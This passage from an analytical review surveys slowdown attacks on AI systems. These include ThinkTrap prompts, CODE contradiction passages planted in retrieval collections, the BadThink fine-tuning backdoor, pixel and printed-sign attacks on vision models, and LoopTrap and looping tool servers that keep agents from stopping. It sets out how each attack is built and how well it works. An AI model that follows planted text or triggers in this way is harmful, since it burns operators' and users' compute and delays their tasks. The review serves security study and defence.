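1. A fixed random matrix expands the 20 numbers into a numerical representation of a 20-token prompt.
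2. The program replaces each part of that representation with the nearest token in an open model's vocabulary.
3. It sends the resulting text to the service and records the length of the reply.
4. An evolution strategy, which samples many candidates around a centre, moves the centre towards those that drew the longest replies.

The resulting prompt can be meaningless. Li and colleagues tested ThinkTrap on eight models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and a model they list as GPT-o4, with a cap of 4,096 output tokens. They report length as a share of that cap and give no clean baseline, so we can't calculate an amplification factor to compare with the other attacks. ThinkTrap drew the longest replies of the five methods tested, except on Meta's Llama 3.2 at very low search budgets. Llama 3.2 isn't a reasoning model, so the attack can lengthen output in general, not only reasoning.

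On four of the models, a search budget of 10,000 tokens was enough to reach the cap. That covers only two full-length replies, so the search can hardly have gained much information before it succeeded. These models may ramble in response to many meaningless prompts. The comparison didn't include random prompts of the same length, which would have tested this explanation.

ThinkTrap was tested against four rival methods, including one labelled as decoy problems, after OverThink. But those decoys were open-ended questions on subjects such as physics and philosophy, not Sudoku grids or long arithmetic, so ThinkTrap's win over them is weak evidence of how it compares with OverThink's best decoys.

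Prompts found for one model mostly failed on others. Those fitted to an 8B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output usually drew fewer than 800 tokens from other Llama models and from unrelated models. They worked much better on models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 data, which suggests that the weakness comes from that training rather than the architecture.

Li and colleagues report that ten prompts a minute can cut a service to about 1% of its normal throughput. They ran the load tests on their own servers and sent commercial services only a limited number of trial queries. One of their servers, which ran an 8B model on four consumer graphics cards with a cap of 32,768 tokens per reply, ran out of memory after about 80 prompts.

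When they lowered the cap, the server still slowed down at 256 tokens per reply, and only a cap of 128 kept it stable. But ten replies a minute at 256 tokens is about 43 tokens a second. Ordinary users asking for a paragraph each at that rate would presumably have slowed it too, so this result mostly reflects how small the server was. A larger machine with eight accelerators and a 70B model also failed at ten prompts a minute. It handled requests in order of arrival, which lets long replies delay every request behind them.

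### Contradictions in a document collection

In retrieval-augmented generation, an application searches a collection of documents and passes the best matches to the model. *CODE* describes an attack built to get through that search, which an OverThink decoy might fail to do. The attacker must be able to add a passage to the collection and must know the question in advance. Three language-model agents write the passage:

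1. One agent drafts three statements that give different numbers for the quantity in question, each with a plausible reason, such as a different counting rule. It adds a claim about how many of the statements are true, and the evidence in the passage contradicts that claim.
2. Another turns the draft into fluent prose. It keeps the names and phrasing of the question, so that the search ranks the passage highly.
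3. A third rewrites the style over several generations while leaving the contradiction alone. It tests each variant on the target model and keeps the one that uses the most reasoning tokens, as long as the search would still find it.

*CODE* used 200 questions from each of two benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts. The search selected the planted passage for every question. The model can't reconcile the claim with the evidence, so it goes back and forth between them.

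| Model | HotpotQA, reasoning tokens | Accuracy | MuSiQue, reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 383 → 7,996 (20.9×) | 50% → 75% | 638 → 8,721 (13.7×) | 35% → 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,549 → 10,721 (6.9×) | 57% → 72% | 2,274 → 12,525 (5.5×) | 42% → 70% |
| Qwen-Plus | 2,252 → 55,665 (24.7×) | 54% → 78% | 3,270 → 70,575 (21.6×) | 39% → 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 941 → 9,795 (10.4×) | 50% → 62% | 1,276 → 10,275 (8.1×) | 41% → 56% |
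| GPT-5.1 | 447 → 3,376 (7.5×) | 72% → 81% | 970 → 5,164 (5.3×) | 51% → 70% |

The researchers don't state the token cap, but Qwen-Plus averaged more than 70,000 reasoning tokens on MuSiQue, so it must have been high.

Accuracy rose in all ten comparisons, by 9 to 34 points, probably because the planted passage contains the right number. The method ties one of the three statements to a reference value for the question, and without the attack the models often lacked the facts they needed. The rise therefore doesn't show that contradictions are harmless. A fairer control would give the same number without the contradiction, but the experiment didn't include one. To write the passage, the attacker also needs to know the answer as well as the question.

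The researchers also report growth of up to 43 times "at the task level". That figure averages the growth factors of individual questions, which gives great weight to questions that normally need little reasoning. For example, if one question goes from 100 tokens to 2,000 and another from 2,000 to 4,000, the average growth factor is 11, but total tokens, which determine the bill, grow only 2.9 times.

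Most of the growth came from the contradiction rather than the style rewriting. A stronger contradiction lengthens reasoning further but starts to affect the answers. On DeepSeek-V3.2, going from three statements to four raised reasoning from 7,446 tokens to 8,460 and lowered accuracy from 89% to 82%.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also lengthen reasoning with a backdoor, which is a behaviour trained into a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Liu, Li and colleagues built such a backdoor in *BadThink* (2026). The attacker must control part of a model's fine-tuning data, for instance by poisoning a public dataset or working at a firm that offers fine-tuning.

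1. The attacker has a language model write long filler in the style of the dataset's own reasoning. A scoring model rates each version for fluency and similarity to real reasoning, and the best versions serve as examples for the next round.
2. The attacker takes some of the training examples, adds the trigger to each question and puts the filler in front of the original reasoning. The trigger is a polite instruction in unusual words, so that ordinary users rarely type it.
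3. The victim fine-tunes the model on the mixed data. It learns to reason normally without the trigger and to write the filler with it.

Liu and colleagues tested six open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The trigger lengthened the fine-tuned models' reasoning by a factor of 7 to 18 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 30 to 64 on GSM8K, compared with prompts without the trigger. As with OverThink, the factor was larger for short questions.

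They describe the two filler lengths as at least 20,000 and 40,000 words. Their example of a triggered reply has only about 10,000 reasoning tokens, so "words" is probably a mistake. They give no separate token cap.

The paper claims that answers stay consistent, but its results support this only for the larger models. On GSM8K, accuracy didn't change at 14B or 32B, but with the longer filler it changed by −82 points for the 1.5B model and −86 for one 7B model. The paper never defines the sign, and its discussion treats a positive change as the problem. A minus sign most naturally means a loss, but a change of more than 80 points in either direction means that most answers changed.

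Poisoning 10% of the examples was enough to make the attack work every time, and the researchers didn't test a smaller share. A tenth of a dataset is a lot for an outsider to slip in unnoticed. In a comparison on a 14B model, the backdoor made reasoning more than twice its typical length in 94% of runs, while an OverThink decoy did so in 20%. But that test put the decoy alongside a maths problem, and OverThink was designed for decoys in documents that the model has to read.

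### Who pays for the attack

Wang et al. and Li et al. study attackers who type the prompts themselves. An attacker who pays by the token pays list price for every extra token. Finding a ThinkTrap prompt costs less than a dollar, but sending ten requests a minute at 4,096 tokens each uses about 2.5 million tokens an hour. At the $4.40 per million tokens that Li et al. list for GPT-o4, this costs $11 an hour, or about $260 a day. The provider receives that money and loses only if other customers have to wait.

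The attack makes more sense when the attacker doesn't pay by the token. In their talk at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, Li and colleagues noted that many services charge a flat subscription, and their paper adds that some hosts offer open models for free. The provider then pays for the computing, but it can still limit or close the attacker's account because the attacker is the customer.

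An attacker pays once to plant content, but other people are charged every time a model reads it. If the attacker spends $5 finding a passage that adds $0.14 to each request, as in the earlier worked example, the victims' losses exceed the attacker's spending after 36 requests and keep growing at no further cost to the attacker. The requests come from many honest customers, so a limit on each account would restrict the victims.

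The damage depends on how often models read the text. OverThink's general decoy works with any question, but a passage made by the *CODE* method has no effect until someone asks the one question it targets.

An attacker who plants content needs the model's answers to be correct, because a wrong answer would lead the victim to investigate. An attacker who sends their own prompts has no reason to care about the reply, which may be why neither Wang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues measured accuracy.

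Either kind of attacker could use the attacks by Si and colleagues and by Liu and colleagues. Si and colleagues mention that their suffixes could be placed in third-party data, but they tested them only at the end of the user's own question. Liu and colleagues likewise put the trigger in the prompt.

| Attack | What the attacker must control | Does the answer stay correct? | Who is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
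| OverThink | Outside text that an application reads | Mostly, with small losses on harder reading tasks | The application's operator |
| Broken questions (Wang and colleagues) | Their own prompts | Usually no correct answer exists | The provider, if the attacker doesn't pay by the token, and other users who wait |
| Excessive Reasoning Attack (Si and colleagues) | An open model's weights for the search, and text after the question | Yes, on 50 questions per benchmark | Whoever runs the model or pays for the call |
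| ThinkTrap (Li and colleagues) | Their own prompts | Not measured | The provider, if the attacker doesn't pay by the token, and other users who wait |
| *CODE* | One passage in the document collection per question, plus the question and its answer | Yes, probably because the passage contains the answer | The application's operator |
| BadThink (Liu and colleagues) | At least 10% of the fine-tuning data in the tests, and a trigger in the prompt | Mostly at 14B and 32B, often not in smaller models | Whoever runs the fine-tuned model |

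## Do images lengthen reasoning as they lengthen captions?

A vision-language model's vision encoder turns each image into a series of numerical vectors, which the language model processes together with the words of the prompt. An attacker can therefore use images as well as text to prolong the model's output. Researchers have repeatedly used images to lengthen the captions and descriptions that such models produce, but there is much less evidence that images also lengthen hidden reasoning.

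### Pictures that keep a caption going

Verbose Images, the 2024 attack that delayed the end token with small pixel changes, has had several successors. Gu and colleagues describe two from 2025. LingoLoop traps a model in a self-referential loop until it reaches its context limit. Verbose-Text Induction tunes the image and the prompt together, and produced more than 10,000 tokens from a single query. For video, VidDoS uses one fixed patch that works on any clip, so the attacker doesn't need to compute anything while the video runs.

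These attacks often make the model keep generating until it reaches the token cap. Gu and colleagues point out that the amplification factor then depends mostly on the cap, which the operator sets, divided by the length of a normal reply.

Older image attacks needed the model's gradients or at least its token probabilities. *ChronoPatch* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) needs only the length of the finished reply. The attack covers 5% of the image with small patches of random colour, mostly near the centre, and counts the tokens in the reply. From 100 candidates it keeps the 32 that drew the longest replies, then mixes and mutates them to refill the set. It repeats this until a reply reaches the length limit, for at most 500 rounds.

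A second stage makes the patches fainter by moving the patched area back towards the original picture. The program checks that the reply stays above a threshold of 1.3 times the normal length for two of the models and twice the normal length for the other two.

The table shows average reply lengths on 1,000 photographs from Flickr30K, a public image collection, with factors computed from the reported figures.

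| Model | Clean reply, tokens | Attacked reply, tokens | Length factor | Latency factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-Large | 23 | 32 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | 126 | 183 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 407 | 921 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| InternVL3-8B | 243 | 1,015 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

InternVL3's output was capped at 1,024 tokens, so its length could not have increased by a factor of more than 4.2. With a cap of 4,096, the factor could have reached 17 if the model had kept generating text.

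On another photo collection, the share of four-word sequences that repeated earlier ones rose from 8% to 66% for InternVL3 and from 0.4% to 30% for Qwen3-VL. A person reading one of these long captions would notice the repetition, but nobody would see the same looping in hidden reasoning.

Xing and colleagues also attacked three commercial services, with at most 500 queries for each. Output tokens, as counted by the providers, grew by 82% on GPT-5, 42% on Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 38% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Response times grew by factors of 2.25, 1.82 and 2.29, respectively.

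All three models can reason before they answer, but the researchers don't state whether reasoning was on and don't count reasoning tokens separately from visible text, so some of the growth could be hidden reasoning. Response times also grew faster than token counts, whereas on the open models the two grew almost in step. Reasoning tokens missing from the counts could explain this gap. Busier servers during the attacked requests could also explain it, although the researchers sent clean and attacked requests in randomised pairs, which should have reduced that effect.

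The attack is also expensive for its effect, because the attacker has to repeat the search for each picture. If the attacker uses all 500 queries and each costs at least as much as a normal reply, the victims' extra spending on output matches the attacker's spending only after the picture has been read about 600 to 1,300 times. The OverThink decoys added far more to each request, and the same block of text worked on any document.

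Larger models also took more queries to attack. In the Qwen3-VL family, the search took an average of 312 queries to reach the cap on the 2-billion-parameter model and 1,093 on the 32-billion-parameter model. Within 500 queries, it succeeded on 92% of pictures for the smallest model and 36% for the largest.

### Why hidden reasoning is a harder target

With an open model, an attacker can use gradients to adjust a picture's pixels step by step to lower a loss, much as Si and colleagues tuned the tokens of their suffixes. This method suits pictures better than text because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. To lengthen a caption, the attacker can use the probability of the end token as the loss.

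The right loss is much less clear for hidden reasoning than for captions. Kumar and colleagues argue that gradient methods need specific target tokens, which a slowdown attack lacks because any long reasoning would do. Suppressing the end token would probably fill the reasoning with incoherent text. Nobody would see that text, but the model must still stop, recover and answer correctly, because an empty reply at the token cap would reveal the attack.

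Gradients also take more compute and memory for long texts, because the attacker has to run the model over the whole text and store the intermediate results to backpropagate from the loss to the image. A normal BLIP-Large caption has about 23 tokens. In the suffix attack by Si and colleagues, the sample solutions had up to 3,000 tokens and the optimiser took 1,000 steps per question, so tuning ten tokens meant processing up to 3 million token positions for each question. Kumar and colleagues think the limit on the length of these samples significantly weakened that attack.

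Closed models provide no gradients. An attacker can tune an image on an open model and try it on a closed one, but Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which such images transferred poorly.

A search that needs only a score would avoid these obstacles. Providers report the number of reasoning tokens, so an attacker could run a search like ChronoPatch's using that count instead of the reply's length. The main difficulty would then be random variation. Xing and colleagues had their open models always choose the most likely next token, so the same picture should produce the same reply each time. Commercial reasoning models vary from call to call, so the attacker would need several calls to score each candidate. Five calls for each of 100 candidates would use up a 500-query budget in one round.

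None of these pixel attacks isolates an effect on hidden reasoning. Xing and colleagues report one combined count, and Gu and colleagues describe the older picture attacks only by output length.

### GPT-5 and the altered pictures

Kumar and colleagues tested hidden reasoning directly, without any optimisation. They gave GPT-5 a picture of a cat or an apple and asked what they should know about it. Some pictures were ordinary photographs, while others contained decoy visuals, meaning extra visual material the question doesn't call for. The researchers changed the art style, added labelled facts or compared the apple with oranges. The cat picture that used the most compute included cat facts in Swahili.

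| Subject | Clean picture, reasoning tokens | Altered pictures, reasoning tokens | Highest factor | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 704 | 1,024, 1,088, 1,152, 1,152 and 1,408 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Apple | 576 | 1,024, 1,088, 1,600 and 1,664 | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The headline factors, 2.0 and 2.9, are the highest results. The lower averages are a better guide to what an attacker could expect from an untested image.

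The table has only one count per picture, and reasoning length varies a lot between calls, but chance alone is unlikely to explain why each clean picture has the lowest count in its set. If the alterations made no difference, the clean cat would have the lowest of its six counts one time in six, and the clean apple the lowest of its five one time in five. Both would happen together one time in 30.

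The counts are also coarse. All are multiples of 64, which suggests that OpenAI reports reasoning tokens in blocks of that size.

The cause of the extra reasoning is harder to identify. A poster of cat facts is relevant to someone who asks what they should know about cats, so a model that reads it carefully isn't wasting tokens as it would be by solving a planted Sudoku. An ordinary infographic might have had the same effect. To separate the effect of the decoys from that of relevant detail, the experiment would have needed detailed pictures without decoys, or a question that the extra material couldn't help answer.

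The replies to the clean and altered apple pictures were very similar, but the cat reply shifted from care advice to facts about bones and muscles. A user would probably not object to either cat answer. However, the question has no single correct reply, so the test can't show that answers stay accurate.

Even the most effective pictures added only 704 and 1,088 reasoning tokens, which would cost about 1.4 and 2.2 cents at Claude Opus 5.5's output price. By comparison, the written OverThink decoy added about 3,000 tokens to a factual question on GPT-5. Kumar and colleagues call the picture attack easily transferable, but they tested it only on GPT-5.

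### Signs in a robot's view

Han, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, study robots that send camera images to a large vision-language model (LVLM) and act on its reply. The attacker, who can't change the model or its instructions but can observe how long the robot takes to respond, places a readable sign where the camera will see it.

The researchers chose readable signs because earlier image attacks tune individual pixels, which requires access to the model's internals or control of the camera. They cite Verbose Images and Hidden Tail as examples. Hidden Tail, a 2025 attack, adds hidden tokens to the end of the output, so extra output can be hidden without being reasoning.

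Most text in a scene has no effect on the length of the reply, so the researchers searched for signs in three stages:

1. **Finding promising texts.** A language model wrote candidate texts of five kinds: calculations, planning or programming tasks, moral dilemmas, requests for careful reflection, and piles of instructions. The researchers placed the texts on road photographs and asked Gemma 3, an open model from Google, what the vehicle should do. They ranked 1,500 candidates by how much longer the reply was than without the text, and then looked for words typical of long replies.
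2. **Combining them.** They split the best texts into five parts: a scenario, a conflict, a demand for reasoning, a rule about format and a final question. A genetic algorithm recombined the parts, with 50 signs per generation for 15 generations, on 20 scenes.
3. **Testing on new scenes.** They placed the four best signs on 3,000 road photographs that the search had not used and queried three models. They ran every combination three times with the sign and three times without it, 216,000 runs in all, and compared median latencies.

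The second stage needed a shortcut, since a successful sign makes the model write for a long time. A full reply could take more than 80 seconds, while the first 32 tokens took about three. The researchers therefore scored each sign by the words in that opening. A word's score was

score(w) = ln[(count in long replies + 1) / (count in short replies + 1)]

where both counts cover only the first 32 tokens, and each group holds the replies to 150 texts from the top or bottom of the ranking. A word that appears 70 times in the long group and never in the short one scores ln 71, or 4.26. A sign's score is the sum over the words in the opening of its reply.

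These scores had a rank correlation of 0.73 with the full latency, where 1 means identical order. This probably overstates how well the shortcut works, because the sample contained only the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring signs from each generation, and extremes are easier to rank than signs with middling scores.

The table gives the latency factors. The digital test covers the four signs on 3,000 photographs, and the printed test is described below.

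| Model | Reasoning model? | Digital signs | Printed sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking | Yes | 1.15 to 2.24 | 4.74 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | Yes | 1.81 to 3.11 | 2.06 |
| Gemma3-27B | No | 2.25 to 6.96 | 2.03 |

The peak of 6.96 was on Gemma 3, the model on which the researchers had tuned the signs, and they treat its results as an upper bound. The highest factor on a model the search had never queried was 3.11.

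Han and colleagues also printed a sign on A3 paper and placed it about 1.9 metres from a camera mounted on a small robotic vehicle in an office. The sign still slowed all three models. The vehicle stood still, and the test used one scene with three runs per measurement. Kimi-VL was the least affected model in the digital test but the most affected here, and a single scene isn't enough to explain why. The researchers suggest that Kimi-VL's emphasis on reasoning makes it more susceptible, but if so, it should have been more affected on the 3,000 photographs too.

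A separate comparison on 100 photographs shows how much the wording of the text in the picture matters. Each number is average latency with the text divided by average latency without it.

| Text in the picture | Kimi-VL | Qwen3-VL | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | 0.97 | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| A request to reason step by step | 1.32 | 1.36 | 3.52 |
| Best text from the first stage | 2.72 | 2.65 | 2.23 |
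| Four OverThink decoys | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1.02 to 1.12 | 2.42 to 3.84 |
| Four ThinkTrap prompts | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.02 to 1.03 | 0.97 to 0.99 |
| One of the four final signs | 4.54 | 3.52 | 16.75 |

The final sign's 16.75 on Gemma 3 in the small comparison is well above 6.96, the highest any sign reached on the full set. The small comparison used different photographs and divided averages instead of medians. The full set gives the better estimate because it is larger and because a few extremely long replies raise a median much less than an average.

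The OverThink decoys barely affected the two reasoning models when the researchers drew the decoys onto the picture. Decoys given as plain text had lengthened the reasoning of all nine models that Kumar and colleagues tested, so putting them in an image seems to remove most of their effect. The models may have treated a maths exercise as irrelevant to driving, or had trouble reading a long block of small text. Han and colleagues conclude that attackers have to tune such text specifically for images.

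### Longer reasoning or longer replies?

The robot study counts everything a model writes as one total, so it can't show how much of the growth was reasoning. The peak result, 6.96, fairly clearly reflects a longer visible reply, because Gemma 3 has no separate reasoning phase. In the study's worked example, the developer's instructions asked for a single sentence, but Gemma 3's reply to a sign opened by announcing an analysis and the other material the sign had requested.

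The other two models write out reasoning before they answer, and their factors of up to 3.11 combine the reasoning and the reply. One example suggests the reasoning grew. With unrelated text in the picture, the model chose an action after 115 tokens. With the evolved sign, it took 714 tokens because it kept describing a dilemma that wasn't in the photograph, noticing the mistake and starting again.

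None of this reasoning was hidden from the researchers, who ran open models on their own hardware. Whether the extra text is hidden matters less for a robot vehicle than for a customer reading an invoice, because the vehicle has to wait for any text that comes before its decision, whether that text is reasoning or explanation.

Han and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it delayed the decision, even if the decision changed. Some of the signs may therefore have altered what the vehicle would do as well as when it would do it.

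### When a late answer matters

The delay comes almost entirely from the number of tokens. In the example above, the 115-token reply took 8.2 seconds and the 714-token reply took 47.7 seconds, or 14 to 15 tokens a second in both cases. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would cover about 110 metres during the first reply and 660 during the second.

Even the normal reply is far too slow for emergency braking, so a vehicle that used this model would need a faster system to avoid collisions. The model could handle only slower decisions, such as whether to change lanes or how to get around an obstacle. The attack would delay those decisions, but the faster system could still brake.

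A latency factor therefore doesn't show whether a robot is in danger. Gu and colleagues say that depends on things including how much of the robot's response time depends on the model, how much spare time the design allows and whether late results pile up. Multiplying a tenth of a second by 4.74 adds less than half a second, while multiplying a minute by 1.15 adds nine seconds.

Seconds are more useful than factors here. In the worst 5% of cases on the 3,000 photographs, the signs added at least 30 seconds for Kimi-VL, 37 for Gemma 3 and 70 for Qwen3-VL. Qwen3-VL had the longest delays, although Gemma 3 had the largest factors. In many other cases the signs added little time, so a robot might pass a sign several times without trouble and then stall on the next approach.

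The outcome also depends on what the robot does while it waits. If it keeps following its last instruction, a long delay could make the new one arrive too late to help. If it stops when the model misses a deadline, it stays safe, but anyone who can print an attack image may be able to halt it.

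## How can planted content keep an agent from finishing?

The attacks described so far lengthen a single reply. An agent makes many calls, and in most agents the model decides after each one whether the work is finished. It bases that decision on a conversation that includes the web pages and tool results it has collected. If an attacker's text in that conversation leads the model to treat the task as incomplete, the run continues even though every reply is of ordinary length.

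### How an agent decides to stop

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopTrap*, distinguish three stopping rules:

- The program asks the model whether the task is complete. AutoGPT, an early autonomous agent, and LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, use this rule.
- The program ends the run when a reply contains a final answer or no tool request. The tool interfaces of Anthropic and OpenAI work this way.
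- Something outside the model checks the result. This can be a known answer, a person's approval or a unit test, which is a short program that runs the agent's code and compares its output with the expected one.

Xu and colleagues state, without giving a count, that the vast majority of production systems decide when an agent is finished from the model's own assessment or the absence of a tool request. Outside text can influence both, because the model reads the whole conversation before making either decision. Language models don't reliably separate their operator's instructions from text on a page they have retrieved, so a sentence on that page about how much checking a good answer needs can make another search more likely.

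An attacker who can't edit a unit test can't change its result, but the test protects the agent only if the program ends the run when the test passes. If the agent runs the test as one more tool, the result goes back to the model, which can still keep checking. Many tasks, such as comparing hotels or summarising a debate, have no such test.

### Early loops that made the task fail

In *Breaking Agents*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2024) describe repeated commands as one of the most common natural failures of agents. They tried to cause this failure deliberately, by making an agent repeat an action until it reached its maximum number of steps without finishing the task. They also tried to trick agents into performing a harmless but wrong action, such as sending an unwanted email.

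One study compared three ways to disrupt an agent: inserting an instruction to repeat the last action, disturbing the input with paraphrases or lookalike characters, and supplying misleading examples. The inserted instruction was the most effective at causing loops, and the attacks made agents fail more than 80% of the time in several scenarios.

The attacks were most effective when the text was in the user's prompt. Text in a tool's output worked only occasionally, so the result is weaker evidence about attacks by outsiders, who can usually write only what the agent retrieves. The researchers also showed that one compromised agent can pass the instruction to others that receive its messages, which then waste their own resources. A language model asked to screen for the attack caught it less often than it caught openly harmful commands, because repeating an ordinary action isn't harmful in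 itself.

### Persuading the agent that work remains

LoopTrap tries to mislead an agent into treating its task as unfinished, so that it keeps working when it could already have answered. Xu and colleagues call this termination poisoning. As with OverThink, the attacker controls only outside text that the agent will read, and can't change it during the run.

They wrote ten strategies of four kinds:

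- **False progress.** The text gives a low or almost complete progress estimate, or a series of stages that never ends.
- **Human biases.** The text claims authority, appeals to the habits of experts, or argues that stopping would waste the effort so far.
- **Task structure.** The text demands checks of earlier checks, or makes each part of the answer depend on another in a circle.
- **Rewards.** The text praises each step or gives the work a mediocre score that the agent could improve.

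The researchers tested these strategies on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require an assistant to search, read files and combine facts. They ran every strategy on every task five times with each of eight models, for a total of 3,000 runs per model. The step factor is the amplification factor for steps.

The fixed texts raised the number of steps 2.33-fold on average. Praise was the most effective strategy, averaging 2.71-fold, and circular requirements were the least effective, averaging 1.99-fold. The increase varied much more between models, from 1.31-fold for GLM-5 to 3.50-fold for GPT-4o-mini. Some texts had no effect, and three of the ten strategies slightly reduced the number of steps Kimi K2 Thinking took.

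### Fitting the text to the agent

LoopTrap itself is an automated attacker built on GPT-4o, and it adapts the text to the target:

1. It asks the target four trivial questions, each once with clean content and once with planted text that tests one weakness. The weaknesses are obeying authority, following staged plans, checking results too thoroughly and getting caught in checks of checks.
2. It chooses a strategy.
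3. A language model writes three versions for the task at hand and rates them, and LoopTrap plants the highest-rated one.
4. If the target takes at least twice its normal number of steps, the attack counts as a success. Otherwise the language model reads the record of the run, works out why the text failed and tries again, up to three times per round.
5. Successful texts become templates for later rounds.

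The score for each weakness is the step factor (steps taken under attack divided by steps normally taken) divided by 5, with a maximum of 1. GPT-4o normally needed two steps to name the largest ocean but took eight when asked in the planted text to verify its own verification. That is a step factor of 4 and a score of 0.8.

Choosing a strategy is a bandit problem, like OverThink's search for costly puzzles. When LoopTrap has no suitable template, it picks the strategy k with the highest value of

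m + 1.5 × √(ln N / n) + 0.3 × w

where m is the strategy's average step factor so far, N the number of rounds, n the number of times it has used this strategy, and w the target's average score on the weaknesses that the strategy exploits. After 20 rounds, the middle term is 2.6 for a strategy tried once and 1.3 for one tried four times. The weakness score can add at most 0.3, so it matters mainly at the start.

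The table shows the average step factors.

| Model | Fixed texts | LoopTrap |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.74 | 4.31 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.50 | 3.87 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.08 | 4.22 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.73 | 3.34 |
| GLM-5 | 1.31 | 2.61 |
| Grok-4 | 3.36 | 4.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.95 | 2.49 |
| Average | 2.33 | 3.57 |

Gemini 3 Pro was among the models most resistant to fixed texts but was the most vulnerable to fitted ones, so a test with fixed texts can make a model look safer than it is. Xu and colleagues also report a peak factor of 25, without naming the model or task, and an average token factor of 3.93.

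LoopTrap at least doubled the number of steps the agent took in 86.3% of the combinations of model and task. A combination counted as a success if any attempt worked, and LoopTrap had 20 rounds of up to three attempts each. A planted page shows each reader only one text, so its success rate would probably be lower. The attacker could test texts on a private copy of the agent first, but would need to know the task, because LoopTrap writes each text for a particular question.

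GPT-4o normally took six steps to work out which two countries in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, have the capitals furthest apart. A generic text about coverage raised this only to seven. A text fitted to the question laid out a research plan about the capitals, and GPT-4o took 24 steps, most of them spent searching one website after another for a table of distances.

### Open-ended tasks and checkable ones

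Attacks worked less well on questions where the model could verify the answer. False authority raised the number of steps 3.58-fold on technology questions and 1.68-fold on maths and logic. Xu and colleagues explain that a model can check a calculation and see that it is finished, but can't tell when a thorough search is finished, because there is always another source to consult.

The explanation is plausible, but the results fit it only loosely. History questions were the most vulnerable overall and general-knowledge questions were comparatively robust, although both ask for facts. The researchers list scientific research among the vulnerable open-ended tasks, yet praise had one of its weakest effects on science questions, at 1.68. Their printed examples all have short factual answers, so the study compares facts that are easier or harder to confirm more than it compares closed questions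 with open-ended work.

They also argue that each model has a stable set of weaknesses, with Kimi K2 Thinking vulnerable to claims of authority and Grok-4 to checks of checks. Their quick test sometimes misidentifies these weaknesses. It identified checks of checks as GPT-4o's main weakness, but in the full study the two strategies of that kind had the smallest effect on GPT-4o of all ten. Removing the quick test lowered the average step factor from 3.57 to 2.95, but on GLM-5 it raised the success rate from 71.8% to 77.0%.

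### How much weight the LoopTrap figures can bear

Some of the figures are suspiciously regular. In all eight models, the factor for appeals to expert habits is 0.87 times the factor for false authority. Other strategies that the researchers assign to the same weakness also have nearly constant ratios. Averages of separate runs should vary more than this, especially since results for each strategy vary considerably between tasks. The table therefore gives little independent support to the idea that models have distinct weaknesses.

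The token factors have the same problem. Xu and colleagues report them for eight models and six attack methods, and all 48 equal the matching step factor times 1.1, to two decimal places. Steps differ in length, so measured token counts wouldn't follow step counts this closely. The researchers don't explain the pattern, but it suggests that they calculated the token figures from the step counts.

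If so, 3.93 probably understates the effect on a real bill, because it leaves out recursive rebilling, in which each step is charged again for the text of earlier steps. If each step adds the same amount of text and the opening prompt is negligible, a run of six steps processes 1 + 2 + … + 6 = 21 units of input, while a run of 21 steps processes 231. The longer run has 3.5 times as many steps but processes 11 times as much input.

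The text also differs from the table on which models are most vulnerable and most resistant to fixed strategies. The text lists GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, while the table lists GPT-4o-mini and GLM-5.

The experiments used a simulator that made up tool results, rather than real websites or search engines. This kept broken links and changing pages from affecting the comparison, but it may also have prolonged the loops. In the geography example, GPT-4o kept opening pages that listed no distances, and a real page might have listed them.

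Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether answers stayed correct, saying they were studying behaviour. In the same example, GPT-4o gave the same wrong answer, Indonesia and the Philippines, with and without the fitted text. Myanmar's capital is about 300 kilometres further from Jakarta than Manila is. Because the original answer was already wrong, the simulated test can't show whether the attack would leave a correct answer correct.

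The main study also used a single agent design, in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls. The researchers repeated the attack on LangChain and LangGraph, two widely used frameworks, and concluded that it carries over. They still used simulated tools, so the repeat addresses only the limit of testing a single design.

### Tools that send the agent in circles

An attacker who runs a tool server can write both the descriptions an agent reads when choosing a tool and the results the tool returns. In *Overthinking Loops in Agents*, Lee, Jang and colleagues (2026) built 14 simple tools on three servers, with text that refers the agent from one call to the next.

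Some planted content repeats text and asks the agent to call the tool again with a higher count. Other content imitates a careful workflow of analysis, validation, refinement and final approval, but the last stage sends the agent back to the first. A third kind adds side tasks, such as listing unusual cases or alternative approaches, and then restarts the list. Each call is a reasonable response to the previous result, but the sequence never ends.

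Zhang and colleagues describe a similar loop in their work on agent billing. It is spread over several tools, so each tool's record contains only part of the evidence.

Lee and colleagues installed the 14 tools alongside ordinary ones and compared the results with the ordinary tools alone. They used two set-ups and ran every configuration five times:

- A general agent had 100 tools drawn at random for each question, and answered graduate-level science questions, competition maths problems and short programming tasks.
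- Qwen-Code, a coding assistant in everyday use, had 44 tools typical of a developer's installation, and worked on seven programming problems.

They tested only models with public weights, because attacking commercial services could break the providers' terms. The table shows the averages for Qwen-Code.

| Model | Tokens, clean → attacked | Token factor | Time, clean → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
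| Kimi K2 Thinking | 31,600 → 343,900 | 10.9 | 176 s → 449 s |
| MiniMax-M2 | 45,900 → 6.5 million | 142.4 | 82 s → 2,260 s |
| Qwen3-Coder | 127,500 → 2.9 million | 22.4 | 77 s → 727 s |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 273,500 → 1.5 million | 5.5 | 222 s → 1,580 s |
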